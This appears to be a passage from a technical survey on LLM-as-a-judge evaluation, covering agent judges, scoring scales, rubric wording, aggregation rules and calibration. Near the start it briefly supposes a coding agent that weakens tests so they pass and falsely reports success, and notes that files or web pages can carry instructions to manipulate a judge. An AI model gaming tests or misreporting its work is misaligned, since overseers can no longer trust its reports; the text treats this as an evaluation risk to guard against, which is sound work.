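Sometimes the transcript doesn't contain the evidence at all. Suppose a coding agent reports that it has fixed a bug and that all tests pass, but the transcript shows no test run. A judge that only reads the transcript can't know whether the report is true, while a judge with tools can run the tests. You and colleagues call such a system an "agent-as-a-judge" and describe its work as a loop:

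$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t), \quad o_t = \Omega(a_t), \quad s_{t+1} = u(s_t, a_t, o_t), \quad \hat{y} = g(s_T)$$

Here s_t is what the judge has established by step t. Its policy π selects the next action a_t, such as running the tests, and o_t is the result. The function u updates s_t with that result, and after T steps g turns everything established into the verdict ŷ. The sequence of checks can be fixed in advance, or the judge can choose each check based on the last result. Among 34 judges with tools that You and colleagues examined, running code and searching were the most common ways of getting evidence.

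They also compared five judges that carry out explicit checks with three that only reason about the supplied text. Of the five, only TIR-Judge-8B, which can run code, was consistently competitive. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge can spot subtle errors despite differences in style, it scored 83.7%, compared with 73.9% for the best reasoning-only judge. On JudgeBench, it scored 66.7%, slightly below the best reasoning-only judge's 67.7%. The other four judges that carry out checks scored between 44.8% and 51.9% on JudgeBench.

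These figures don't isolate the effect of gathering evidence, because the judges also differ in their underlying models and training. Most of the judges are small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The benchmarks also supply both answers in full, so a judge has less to gain from looking elsewhere than in the coding-agent case.

Each additional check takes time and money and can introduce its own errors. The judge may test the wrong claim, find a weak source or misread a result, and the verdict will still appear to rest on evidence. If the coding agent weakened the tests to make them pass, a judge that runs them will correctly observe that they pass but reach the wrong verdict. Web pages and files can also contain instructions meant to manipulate the judge, so You et al. recommend limiting what its tools can do and having a person review cases it can't safely resolve.

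## Are described categories more reliable than numbers?

After extracting evidence, the leap-year judge reaches a verdict by choosing "holds", "wavers" or "abandons". Replacing a 0–100 score with these categories both cuts the judge's options from 101 to three and gives each option a written description. An evaluator could instead use a checklist of yes/no questions, such as whether the model repeated its original answer and whether it expressed new doubt.

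A study that reports better results with "categories" may have made any of these changes. Most experiments vary the number of levels, and their results give little reason to prefer a few levels to many. Very few experiments vary only the descriptions, which matter most to the case for a judge that extracts evidence, chooses a described category and computes the score by rule.

### How many levels a judge really uses

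In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three judges evaluate the same 15,406 chatbot responses, about four for each of 4,000 prompts. The judges were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, all with reasoning switched off. Each judge rated responses one at a time in three formats (accept or reject, a score from 1 to 5, and a score from 0 to 100) and compared responses in two others. To select training data, the researchers kept the highest-scoring response to each prompt and broke ties at random.

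On the 0–100 scale, the judges used only 33 to 37 of the 101 values. Between 75% and nearly 100% of their scores were multiples of five, and DeepSeek gave 70% of the responses a 45, 65, 75 or 85. Even a count of distinct values overstates the detail, because a score that appears twice counts as much as one that appears thousands of times. Gondara and colleagues therefore calculated how many equally used levels would produce the same number of ties:

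$$D = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

Here p_i is the share of responses that receive score i. A judge that accepts half of the responses and rejects half has 1 / (0.25 + 0.25) = 2 levels. By this measure, the 0–100 scale was equivalent to 7.0 to 9.9 levels, depending on the judge. A related measure based on entropy gave 9.1 to 12.4. The 1–5 scale was equivalent to 3.3 to 4.4 levels, so a scale with twenty times as many values gave only two to three times as much detail.

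The table shows DeepSeek's results. The last column gives the share of prompts for which the selected response was also GPT-4's favourite, or one of its favourites. Random selection would have reached 35.7%.

| Format | Effective levels | Prompts with a tie for the top score | Selected response was GPT-4's favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 2.0 | 78% | 50.5% |
| 1–5 | 4.2 | 60% | 58.2% |
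| 0–100 | 7.0 | 45% | 60.7% |

When the judges could only accept or reject, all three gave tied top scores on 77–78% of prompts, so most selections were random. The other judges also matched GPT-4 most often on the 0–100 scale, but this measures agreement with another LLM rather than with human graders. The 1–5 prompt labelled its levels only "very poor" to "excellent", so the comparison tests the number of levels and not behavioural anchors.

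The differences between formats largely disappeared after training. Gondara and colleagues trained 66 versions of a small model on different selections of data and had four other LLMs judge the results. Models trained on selected data usually beat those trained on random data, but no format beat another according to more than one of the four judges. The accept-or-reject format did slightly worse than the 1–5 scale in all 12 comparisons, but the margins were too small for the experiment to confirm.

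The two comparison formats avoided many ties but introduced position bias. When given two copies of the same response, Nemotron called a tie only 42% of the time and tended to pick the first copy. DeepSeek and Qwen called a tie at least 96% of the time, but when the responses differed, both slightly favoured the second one.

Ties make it harder to select the best response, but they don't matter when counting how many transcripts cross a threshold. A split judge can reduce ties by adding up scores on several criteria. Three criteria with three categories each give seven possible totals, and ten yes/no criteria give eleven. Averaging repeated verdicts also breaks ties, and Gondara and colleagues note that their results apply only to judges that give a single, most likely answer.

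### Why two versions of Kendall's tau disagree

The best format also depends on the statistic. Kendall's tau compares two rankings pair by pair. C is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and D is the number that they put in opposite orders. The two common versions treat ties differently:

$$\tau_a = \frac{C-D}{n_0}, \qquad \tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(n_0-n_1)(n_0-n_2)}}$$

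n_0 is the number of all pairs, n_1 the number that the judge ties, and n_2 the number that the reference ties. Under DeepSeek, τ_b ranked accept or reject first among the five formats (0.548, compared with 0.515 for the 0–100 scale), and τ_a ranked it last (0.222, compared with 0.384).

Gondara and colleagues explain this with three responses that the reference ranks a, b, c from best to worst. A yes/no judge accepts a and b and rejects c. It gets two of the three pairs right and ties the third, so τ_a is 2/3, or 0.67. τ_b has a smaller denominator because of the tie, so it is 2/√(2 × 3), or 0.82. But the judge doesn't separate a from b, so anyone using it to find the best response would pick a only half the time.

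Suppose a judge with a finer scale always puts c last and orders a and b correctly two times out of three. It produces no ties, so τ_a and τ_b are equal, and both average 0.78. The finer judge scores higher than the yes/no judge on τ_a but lower on τ_b, even though it picks the best response two thirds of the time. τ_a is the better guide for an evaluator who needs to rank responses.

### Scales that end at 5, 10 or 100

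Li, Zhao and colleagues (*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2026) changed only the range of the grading scale and kept its level of detail the same. Twelve graduate students and six LLMs rated 150 items from six benchmarks on three scales, and both groups could use fractions on all three. The LLMs were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral 7B. The table compares the average human score with the average LLM score.

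| Scale | Intraclass correlation | Average gap, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

The 0–5 scale ranked first overall, but its lead over 0–100 is small for a sample of 150 items. It had the highest correlation on four of the six benchmarks. The 0–100 scale was best for rating how similar two sentences are, and 0–10 was best on MT-Bench. Gemini's and Mistral's ratings agreed with people's slightly more on 0–100 than on 0–5.

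The weak result for 0–10 may come partly from the human raters, who also had to switch scales. The six men agreed with each other less on 0–10 (0.836) than on the other two scales (about 0.90), while agreement among the six women hardly changed. The men's agreement with the LLMs also fell further on 0–10 than the women's did.

These results seem to conflict with those of Vaugrante and Hagendorff, whose judges were more accurate on finer scales. But their coarser scales allowed only whole numbers, and their 0–1 scale with decimals did as well as 0–100, so how finely a judge can score seems to matter more than the range. A 0–5 scale with decimals would fit both studies if the judge uses the decimals, which G-Eval's judges mostly did not do.

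The choice of scale still affects individual scores. Li, Zhao and colleagues converted each judge's scores on the three scales to a common range and compared them. The intraclass correlation averaged 0.958 for moral dilemmas but only 0.740 on MT-Bench, so an evaluator shouldn't treat results from different scales as interchangeable.

### Yes/no criteria

LLM judges often agree with people more when the criteria are yes/no. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark of long research reports, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether reports met detailed criteria. Their agreement with human annotators, measured by macro F1, was 0.72 to 0.76 with two possible verdicts and 0.53 to 0.57 when they could also give partial credit. Macro F1 gives rare verdicts as much weight as common ones.

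*ResearchRubrics* attributes the gap to the ambiguity of partial credit. Some of the gap would appear anyway, because agreeing on one of two options is easier than agreeing on one of three. Random guessing scores about 0.50 with two equally common verdicts and 0.33 with three.

This effect may be strong in CHARM-100, the 100 synthetic conversations that Rao and Callison-Burch used to test Autorubric. A language model wrote both the conversations and the reference labels. The table gives Gemini-3-Flash's results on all six criteria.

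| Criterion | Options | Exact match | Within one step | Share of the most common reference label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Yes/no | 87% | – | 72% |
| Response length | 3, unordered | 81% | – | 66% |
| Naturalness | 4, ordered | 58% | 93% | 36% |
| Satisfaction | 4, ordered | 42% | 85% | 33% |
| Specificity | 4, ordered | 40% | 86% | 27% |
| Helpfulness | 4, ordered | 38% | 85% | 34% |

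The yes/no criterion looks by far the most reliable partly because a judge that always answered "yes" would have scored 72% on it. Gemini caught only 17 of the 28 factually wrong responses.

Most errors on the ordered criteria came from leniency at the top of the scale. Gemini chose "very satisfied" for 61 conversations, compared with 19 in the reference labels, and did not choose "somewhat satisfied" for any of the 28 conversations with that label. Merging the four levels into two after the fact raises the exact match rate from 42% to 76% for satisfaction, from 38% to 78% for helpfulness and from 58% to 86% for naturalness, but only because confusion between the merged levels no longer counts as an error. Evaluators who need to tell "somewhat" from "very" lose that information.

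Rao and Callison-Burch warn against reading the table as a ranking of formats. Factual accuracy is the only yes/no criterion, so nobody can tell whether its format or its subject made it easier. The answer options are also short labels, so the test does not cover full behavioural anchors.

In their second test set, Gemini-3-Flash applied 27 yes/no criteria to students' chemistry answers that people had already graded. Over about 30 answers per criterion, its agreement with the human grades ranged from 97% (kappa 0.93) on whether the answer mentions a higher core charge to 16% (kappa −0.39) on whether it gives a partial explanation of ionization energy. A yes/no format therefore doesn't guarantee reliability.

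The two criteria with the lowest agreement both asked about partial explanations. Agreement may have been low because the graders ticked "partial" only when an answer fell short of "full", while the judge ticked it whenever part of the explanation was present. Anchors that overlap in this way would also cause disagreement on a sycophancy scale.

### Shuffling, examples and repeated votes

Evaluators often try to make categories more reliable by shuffling the options, adding graded examples or taking a majority vote. Rao and Callison-Burch tested these measures on 80 of the CHARM-100 conversations with three judges. The standard setup used shuffling and three examples. The table shows how often the standard setup exactly matched the reference labels, then how many percentage points each variation changed that rate.

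| Setup | Gemini-3-Flash | GPT-5.4-nano | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.4% | 51.0% | 19.4% |
| Without shuffling | −0.4 | −4.3 | +4.6 |
| Without examples | −0.6 | −2.7 | +2.1 |
| Several votes from the same model | +0.9 to +1.1 | −2.0 to −4.1 | +2.1 to +5.4 |
| Without any of these measures | −3.1 | −2.7 | −0.2 |

The choice of judge mattered far more than any of the measures. A majority vote across the three models reached 57.1%, worse than Gemini alone. Each setup ran only once, so differences of a few points may be noise, but these results don't support using the same setup for every model.

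### Numbers, letters and the order of the levels

The order and names of a rubric's levels can change the scores. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) kept the descriptions of five levels fixed, but listed the levels from 5 to 1 or in random order, and replaced the numbers with letter grades or Roman numerals. The table shows the share of scores that changed on BiGGen-Bench, and the Spearman correlation with human scores.

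| Presentation | GPT-4o: scores changed | GPT-4o: correlation | Qwen3-8B: scores changed | Qwen3-8B: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | – | 0.567 | – | 0.509 |
| 5 to 1 | 23.6% | 0.584 | 46.2% | 0.522 |
| Random order | 22.6% | 0.595 | 34.9% | 0.483 |
| Letters | 18.2% | 0.563 | 30.5% | 0.484 |
| Roman numerals | 16.5% | 0.575 | 33.0% | 0.481 |

Listing the options from 5 to 1 changed nearly a quarter of GPT-4o's scores, mostly by one point, but barely affected its agreement with people. The three other judges, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and Mistral Small, also changed a substantial share of their scores.

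Reference answers had a larger effect. Adding a reference answer worth 5 points changed 45.5% of GPT-4o's scores on the same benchmark but also improved agreement with people. Reference answers worth 1 to 4 points were riskier, because several judges then gave similar scores to the responses they were grading. Li, Dou and colleagues began the research after one example of a 4-point response shifted the scores of unrelated responses in a test of a financial assistant. Evaluators who add examples to behavioural anchors should therefore check whether the examples shift other responses towards the same category.

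These experiments had no repeat runs for comparison, so some of the changes may be ordinary variation between runs. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) corrected for this. The researchers kept every description and reversed the numbers, so that "5 = excellent" became "1 = excellent". They converted the reversed scores back (on a five-point scale, by subtracting them from 6) and compared them with the originals. If a judge relies on the descriptions, these two sets of scores should match as often as scores from two runs with the same rubric.

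None of the seven judges managed this on every benchmark. The table shows four of them on SummEval, a set of news summaries.

| Judge | Same score, same rubric twice | Same score, numbers reversed | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 65% | 25 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98% | 81% | 17 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 82% | 4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 78% | 3 |

Gemma was the most repeatable of the seven judges on this benchmark but had the second-largest drop, so its consistency depended partly on the numbers staying where they were. Newer models also had drops, with GPT-5.4's reaching 15 points on MT-Bench, which uses a ten-point scale. The 122-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 did worse than the 27-billion version on four of the five benchmarks.

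On SummEval, six of the seven judges had their smallest drop on factual consistency, which they could check against the source article, and larger drops on coherence and relevance. Kim and colleagues suggest that judges rely more on the numbers when they have nothing external to check against, but GPT-5.4 showed the opposite pattern.

Averaging the normal and reversed scores raised agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 cases, usually by 0.01 to 0.02 in Kendall's tau. Part of that gain may come from averaging any two scores. A split judge might avoid the problem because its prompt needs no numbers, but Kim and colleagues did not test unnumbered categories. Their results for letter grades suggest that replacing numbers with other labels won't remove the problem entirely, although letter grades also have a familiar ranking.

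### Changing only the wording

A clean test of behavioural anchors would keep the evidence and the number of categories the same and change only the wording of the categories, for instance from the single word "wavers" to its full description. Such experiments are rare. Yamauchi and colleagues came close when they removed the descriptions of scores 2, 3 and 4, which slightly improved the judge's agreement with people. Hong and colleagues report that RULERS gave steadier scores when they reworded a rubric without changing its meaning, but it also differs from direct rating in other ways.

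Some judges' verdicts depend surprisingly little on a criterion's meaning. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the criteria for 1,000 medical conversations from the benchmark HealthBench so that they meant the opposite. The responses stayed the same, so every verdict should have flipped. Only 16.8% did for responses by Gemma, and 32.2% for responses by Llama. Mistral-7B, a small model, wrote the reversed criteria, so poor rewrites may explain some of the failures despite a manual check.

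A judge can also explain correctly how a criterion applies and still return the wrong option. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the response does not ask the user follow-up questions. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) reports a check in which Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a response broke this rule, then marked the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna made the same mistake at its lowest reasoning setting. Naming the category after the behaviour ("asks a follow-up question") and letting code decide whether that counts as a pass would avoid the double negative of marking a "does not ask" criterion as "not met".

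Adding examples and context to a rubric can raise one judge's agreement with human graders and lower another's. Huynh and colleagues tested this on five criteria for argumentative essays, scoring each criterion in a separate call. GPT-4o's agreement rose on all five, by 0.05 to 0.11 in Kendall's tau. Llama-3.1-70B's fell by 0.02 to 0.04 on three criteria and hardly changed on the other two.

Han and Kim ran the most careful test of wording with recent models. Their judges were Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They broke the rubrics of three benchmarks into 75 clauses and found those on which the judges disagreed most. Opus 5.5 then rewrote 23 of these and, as a control, 23 others in the same way.

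On SummEval, rewriting the contested clauses raised Krippendorff's alpha among the judges from 0.577 to 0.646, while it was 0.572 with the control. Agreement with human experts, measured by Kendall's tau, did not improve. It was 0.501 with the original rubric, 0.494 after the rewrite and 0.516 with the control, differences small enough to be chance. On the other two benchmarks, HealthBench and a set of dialogues, neither agreement among the judges nor agreement with humans clearly improved.

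Even this experiment did not isolate the effect of wording, because about half of the rewritten contested clauses also gained examples. On HealthBench only the wording changed, but the five rewritten clauses applied to just 15% of the items, so a real effect could have gone unnoticed.

A plausible explanation for the SummEval result is that rewriting an ambiguous clause can make judges agree on a reading that the human graders don't share. For example, if judges disagree about whether "I may be wrong" counts as new doubt, a rewrite can settle the question either way. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement between judges to find ambiguous clauses, and a small set of human labels or the annotators' original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

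## Should a fixed rule or the judge combine the parts into a score?

The judge and the human graders can read every clause the same way and still give different scores, because they may turn the categories into a number differently. AutoSCORE leaves that step to the model, while a split judge uses a fixed rule. The rule sets the spacing between categories, the weights and the penalties, and a poor choice for any of these distorts every score in the same way.

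### From a lookup table to automatic failure

The simplest rule is a lookup table, such as 2 for "holds", 1 for "wavers" and 0 for "abandons". This table assumes that wavering lies halfway between the other two. Suppose one model wavers in all ten conversations, while another holds in five and abandons its answer in five. Both average 1. If "wavers" is worth 0.5 instead, the second model scores higher, by 1 to 0.5. If it is worth 1.5, the first model scores higher, by 1.5 to 1. The anchors don't determine which spacing is right, so an evaluator should publish the share of responses in each category as well as the average.

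With several criteria, the usual rule is a weighted sum. Rao and Callison-Burch's toolkit Autorubric computes it like this:

$$\text{score} = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i v_i w_i}{W_+}\right)$$

Here v_i is 1 if the response meets criterion i and 0 if it does not, or a value between 0 and 1 that the evaluator has assigned to the chosen category. w_i is the criterion's weight, and W₊ is the sum of the positive weights. A criterion with a negative weight is a penalty. The clip function turns results below 0 into 0 and results above 1 into 1. (If a rubric has only penalties, the score starts at 1 and falls in proportion to the penalties that apply.)

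A rubric for the café conversation might give 5 points for saying that costs exceed income, 2 for answering the question about the lease, 1 for suggesting a way to close the gap, and −4 for endorsing a claim that the user's figures contradict. The chatbot answered the question but endorsed the false claim, so its score is (2 − 4)/8 = −0.25, which is clipped to 0. A reply that only talks about coffee beans also gets 0, although it does less harm. A reply that says that costs exceed income and answers the question, but still calls the numbers healthy, gets (5 + 2 − 4)/8 = 0.375.

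As that last reply shows, any sum has the weakness that good points can offset a serious fault. This matters in *InvisibleBench* (Madad, 2025), a test of chatbots that support people caring for relatives. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scored the conversations on five dimensions. Belonging (cultural fit, relationship quality and practical support) counts for 34% of the total and safety for 20%. DeepSeek Chat v3 came first with 75.9%, above the benchmark's pass mark of 70%, even though its safety score was 27.3%.

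InvisibleBench therefore adds an override:

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if any turn triggers an automatic failure} \\ 100 \times \sum_d \tilde{w}_d x_d & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

x_d is the share of the available points that the chatbot earned on dimension d, and w̃_d is the dimension's weight, rescaled so that the weights of the dimensions that apply to the scenario add up to 1. Four things trigger an automatic failure: missing an explicit sign of crisis, giving medical advice, giving harmful information, and encouraging the user to depend on the chatbot. To pass, a model needs at least 70% and no automatic failures. Madad had not yet compared the judge's scores with human ones.

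An override also lets one wrong verdict decide the whole score. A judge that checks four conditions on each of 20 turns has 80 chances to raise a false alarm. If each check raises one 1% of the time, independently of the others, 55% of harmless conversations will get a 0. InvisibleBench requires the judge to quote evidence, so a person can check the automatic failures before anyone acts on them.

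A similar risk arises when one verdict determines which questions the judge answers next. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, edited responses so that each broke known criteria, then asked judges to identify those criteria. When the faults were spread over several topics, DeepSeek-V4-Flash identified exactly the right set in 23.9% of responses if it checked every criterion. The figure fell to 16.4% if it first chose the topics that seemed to contain a fault and checked only the criteria in those, which meant it missed every fault in a topic it had wrongly cleared.

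### What a rule does to the judge's errors

Suppose code adds up ten yes/no verdicts, and the judge gets each one wrong 5% of the time at random. The standard deviation of the error in the total is

$$\sqrt{10 \times 0.05 \times 0.95} \approx 0.69$$

A response that deserves a 6 will usually get a 5, a 6 or a 7. Over 100 responses these errors largely cancel out, and the average has a standard error of about 0.07.

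In Zhu's test, nearly all the judge's errors raised the score. Each answer lacked about 4.5 elements, and the judge accepted 10.4% of these absent elements, so the total rose by 0.104 × 4.5, or 0.47 points on average. Grading more answers doesn't reduce this rise. A longer checklist doesn't either, as the table shows for answers with the same share of absent elements.

| Error, as a share of the scale | Ten items | Forty items |
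|---|---|---|
| Random errors on 5% of items (standard deviation) | 6.9% | 3.4% |
| Accepting 10.4% of absent items (average rise) | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The rise is also larger for worse answers, because they have more absent elements for the judge to accept. An answer with one correct element out of ten gains 0.94 points and an answer with nine gains 0.10, so the gap between them shrinks from 8 points to 7.2. A lenient judge therefore understates the difference in quality between a good model and a bad one.

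Even random errors cancel less if they are positively correlated. If a halo effect gives them a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation of the total rises from 0.69 to 1.15.

An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can correct an average. Lee, Zeng and colleagues, in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, propose such a correction for pass/fail verdicts. Its standard form is

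$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\hat{p} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

p̂ is the share of responses that the judge passes, q₁ is the share of good responses that it passes, and q₀ is the share of bad responses that it fails. Suppose a judge fails 10% of good responses and passes 30% of bad ones. If only 20% of a model's responses are good, the judge passes 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 42%. The formula gives (0.42 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.7 + 0.9 − 1), which is 20% again.

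The error rates have to come from a human-labelled sample, and the framework of Lee and colleagues widens the confidence interval to account for that sample's size. The correction does not identify which of the passed responses were bad, and it gives a wrong result if the judge is more lenient with the tested model than with the sample.

### A weighted sum against the judge's own total

A judge that gives the total itself may weigh the criteria inconsistently, as Meehl's clinicians did, but it can also take into account a fault that makes every good point irrelevant.

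*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods by using the scores from each to train models, and the judge's overall score produced better models than the fixed rule. For the fixed rule, GPT-4o-mini checked each criterion and code computed a weighted sum, with fixed weights for "essential", "important" and "optional" criteria and for pitfalls. For the overall score, the same judge saw the whole list and gave one score from 1 to 10.

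This is evidence against the fixed rule, but it comes from one small 2024 judge and one set of hand-picked weights. The two versions also differed in how the judge read the criteria (one by one or all together), so the rule may not explain the difference in results. And a score that works well as a training signal isn't necessarily closer to human grades.

Qian and colleagues kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and changed only how code combined them. The simplest version weighted each criterion by an importance score from 1 to 5 that a model had assigned. The other three passed the weights through a hierarchy of topics, reduced the influence of overlapping criteria, or did both. Across the four versions, the preferred response in a pair got the better total 72.2% to 73.2% of the time with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as judge, and 71.3% to 73.3% of the time with Llama 3.1 405B.

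So elaborate formulas added almost nothing once the criteria had sensible weights. The experiment tested neither equal weights nor totals given by the judge, so it can't show whether weights are necessary or whether code combines the parts better than the judge does.

### Weighting criteria by importance

*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) did include equal weights. In its example, one response correctly names Paris as the capital of France, while another names the wrong city but has a heading and a friendly closing. If correctness, the heading and the closing have equal weight, the wrong answer wins by two to one.

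Their method asks a model which criterion in each pair matters more, presenting the pair in both orders, and treats the more important one as worth a fixed multiple of the other. In the Paris example, where correctness matters more than either of the other two criteria, a multiple of 2 gives weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so the responses tie. A multiple of 3 gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the correct answer wins. When no set of weights matches every comparison exactly, the method arranges the comparisons in a matrix and uses its principal eigenvector as a compromise. If the comparisons contradict each other too much, the model goes through them again.

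Every method used the same verdicts from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and GPT-4.1 supplied the weights. The table shows how often the total favoured the preferred response. The importance-levels column uses the weighting step from Gunjal and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Equal weights | Model states weights | Importance levels | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1% | 77.8% | 78.2% | 79.5% |
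| ResearchQA | 58.3% | 58.9% | 60.4% | 61.2% |
| JudgeBench | 76.2% | 77.0% | 76.3% | 78.3% |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0% | 73.1% | 76.0% | 76.9% |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 80.5% | 80.2% | 81.6% | 81.8% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0% | 72.3% | 74.6% | 76.2% |

Pairwise comparison beat equal weights by 1.3 to 4.2 points. Some of the gain may come from tuning, because the researchers chose the multiple and the threshold for contradictions separately for each benchmark. Three coarse levels of importance achieved much of the gain on several benchmarks, while asking the model for exact weights made two results slightly worse. The criteria in these benchmarks differ for every prompt, so a model has to set the weights. A sycophancy evaluator who uses one rubric for thousands of transcripts can instead have experts set them once.

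However, a criterion's influence depends on the judge as well as on its weight. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a criterion's influence on the average total is its weight times the judge's "gain", which is the difference between the average score the judge gives when a response meets the criterion and when it does not. Suppose a judge marks one criterion as met in 95% of the responses that meet it and 5% of those that don't, and marks another as met in 80% and 50%. The gains are 0.9 and 0.3, so with equal weights the second criterion has a third of the first one's influence.

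Dividing each score by its gain, the obvious remedy, can make the ranking less accurate. When Fan and colleagues did this for Mistral-7B, using the correct labels to calculate the gains, the share of response groups in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. Dividing by a small gain also magnifies the noise in that criterion, so a criterion that the judge can barely recognise counts for more without becoming more accurate. Rewriting such a criterion is better than giving it more weight.

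The scores above came from the probabilities that Mistral-7B gave to "yes" and "no", which carry more detail than the verdicts alone. When code counted only the yes verdicts, the share of groups in the right order dropped from 75.3% to 31.4%, largely because of ties. For the newer Qwen3.6-27B, it dropped from 84.9% to 62.8%. Ties did little harm when only the winner mattered, since Qwen still picked a best response 95.0% of the time by counting, compared with 96.2% using the probabilities.

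Fan and colleagues also compared equal weights with the benchmark's official ones. Across ten combinations of judge and formula, the official weights ranked responses better than equal weights in four, worse in four and equally well in two. They take this as a sign that weighting criteria by importance is unreliable. But the ranking they use as the correct one is based on the number of criteria met, which treats all criteria as equally important, so the test was bound to favour equal weights.

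### Weighting verdicts by certainty

A rule can also give less weight to verdicts that the judge is unsure about. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, put each criterion to the judge in six wordings. The majority decides the verdict, and the weight depends on how unusual such a split is in a sample of about 2,000 verdicts with known answers:

$$\tilde{w} = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{N + 1}$$

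s is the share of wordings that disagree with the majority, s_i is the share that disagreed with the correct answer for verdict i in the sample, and N is the size of the sample. With a unanimous vote, s is 0, every s_i is at least as large, and the weight is 1. With a vote of four to two, s is one third. If a third or more of the wordings were wrong for only 12% of the sample, the weight is about 0.12. Code then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

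The judges were DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen 3.8 Max and GLM 5.3, all from 2026. On five benchmarks, the method picked the preferred response 1.5 to 13.4 percentage points more often than equal weights did. The full method also changes some verdicts by majority vote, so Pan and colleagues tested the two parts separately. Voting with equal weights changed accuracy by −0.2 to +5.7 points. Applying certainty weights, based on only two wordings, to the original verdicts raised accuracy by 0.8 to 9.1 points, which was more than voting did in every case.

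These are the largest gains from any change to the rule, but the method weights criteria by the judge's certainty, not by their importance. Judges find tone and helpfulness harder to assess than format, so the method gives these subtler criteria less weight, though they may matter most in a test for sycophancy. It also gives full weight to confident mistakes, such as a unanimous vote for "holds" from a judge that overlooks the 29-day calendar page in all six wordings.

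### Fitting the rule to human scores

An evaluator can estimate the values from human grades instead of choosing them by hand. For example, people could grade a sample of the leap-year replies from 0 to 10. If the replies the judge calls "holds" average 9, "wavers" 3 and "abandons" 1, those averages can replace 2, 1 and 0. The evaluator then doesn't have to assume that the categories are equally spaced, though a rare category may need a large sample. RULERS also includes a step of this kind.

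Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative LLM Judges*, fit a more complex formula. The judge writes an explanation and a score as usual, and a regression then predicts the score that a person would give:

$$f(e, b) = \theta^\top \phi(e) + \beta b + c$$

b is the judge's score, φ(e) is a list of numbers that represents the text of the explanation, and θ, β and c are values fitted to human grades. If θ and c are 0 and β is 1, the formula returns the judge's own score, so in principle the fit can keep the original score when it can't improve on it.

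On summaries that people had rated from 1 to 7, fitting the formula to 859 examples cut the mean squared error of Prometheus-7B, a model specialised in grading, from 6.346 to 2.626. 86 examples were enough for an improvement. But the ranking of the summaries got worse, with Kendall's tau falling from 0.272 to 0.214. For Llama-3.1-8B, the error fell from 4.697 to 2.700 and tau from 0.184 to 0.128.

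Most of the improvement probably comes from moving the scores to the right part of the scale. The fitted scores had a correlation of only 0.323 with the human scores. For a well-fitted linear formula, the squared error is the variance of the human scores times one minus the squared correlation, so that variance is about 2.9. A program that always gave the average human score would have had a squared error of about 2.9, not much worse than the fitted formula's 2.626.

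A larger judge, Llama-3.1-70B with no fitting, had the opposite strengths. Its squared error was 5.143, but its tau was 0.380, so it was much better at ordering the summaries. An evaluator needs the fitted scale to count responses above a threshold, but the larger judge is better for picking the best one. On HelpSteer2, a set of rated chatbot answers, fitting improved both the error and the order for the two small judges, so fitting does not always worsen the order. The journal version, *Quantitative LLM Judges Using Post-Hoc Score Calibration* (2026), claims consistent improvement only on the measures that the formulas optimise. Neither small judge is current, and a newer judge whose scores were already better scaled would gain less from fitting.

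Simpler mappings use only the judge's answers. *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (2025) describes judges that never gave a negative verdict on tasks where people often did. A linear mapping fitted to a few examples can convert such a judge's mildly positive verdicts into the lower scores people would give, but it can't distinguish between two responses that got the same answer from the judge. *SAJA* comes closest to a split judge with a fitted rule, since a single call fills in a structured rubric and a small trained model converts the answers into a score. A mapping from a few categories is also easier to inspect than one based on the text of an explanation, where it is hard to tell which words changed the score.

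### Points in HealthBench and lies in MASK

For *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025), physicians wrote criteria for 5,000 medical conversations and gave each criterion a weight between −10 and 10 points. GPT-4.1 decides only whether a response meets each criterion. Code adds the points for the criteria met and divides by the total positive points available. If a conversation has criteria worth 10, 7, 3 and −8 points, a response that meets the last three gets (7 + 3 − 8)/20, or 0.1.

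A response that meets only the negative criterion keeps its score of −0.4, because HealthBench clips only the average over all conversations. Harmful responses therefore lower a model's result more than useless ones do. But the size of the penalty depends on the total of the rubric's positive criteria. Meeting a −10 criterion lowers the response's score by 1 if the positive criteria add up to 10, but by only 0.17 if they add up to 60.

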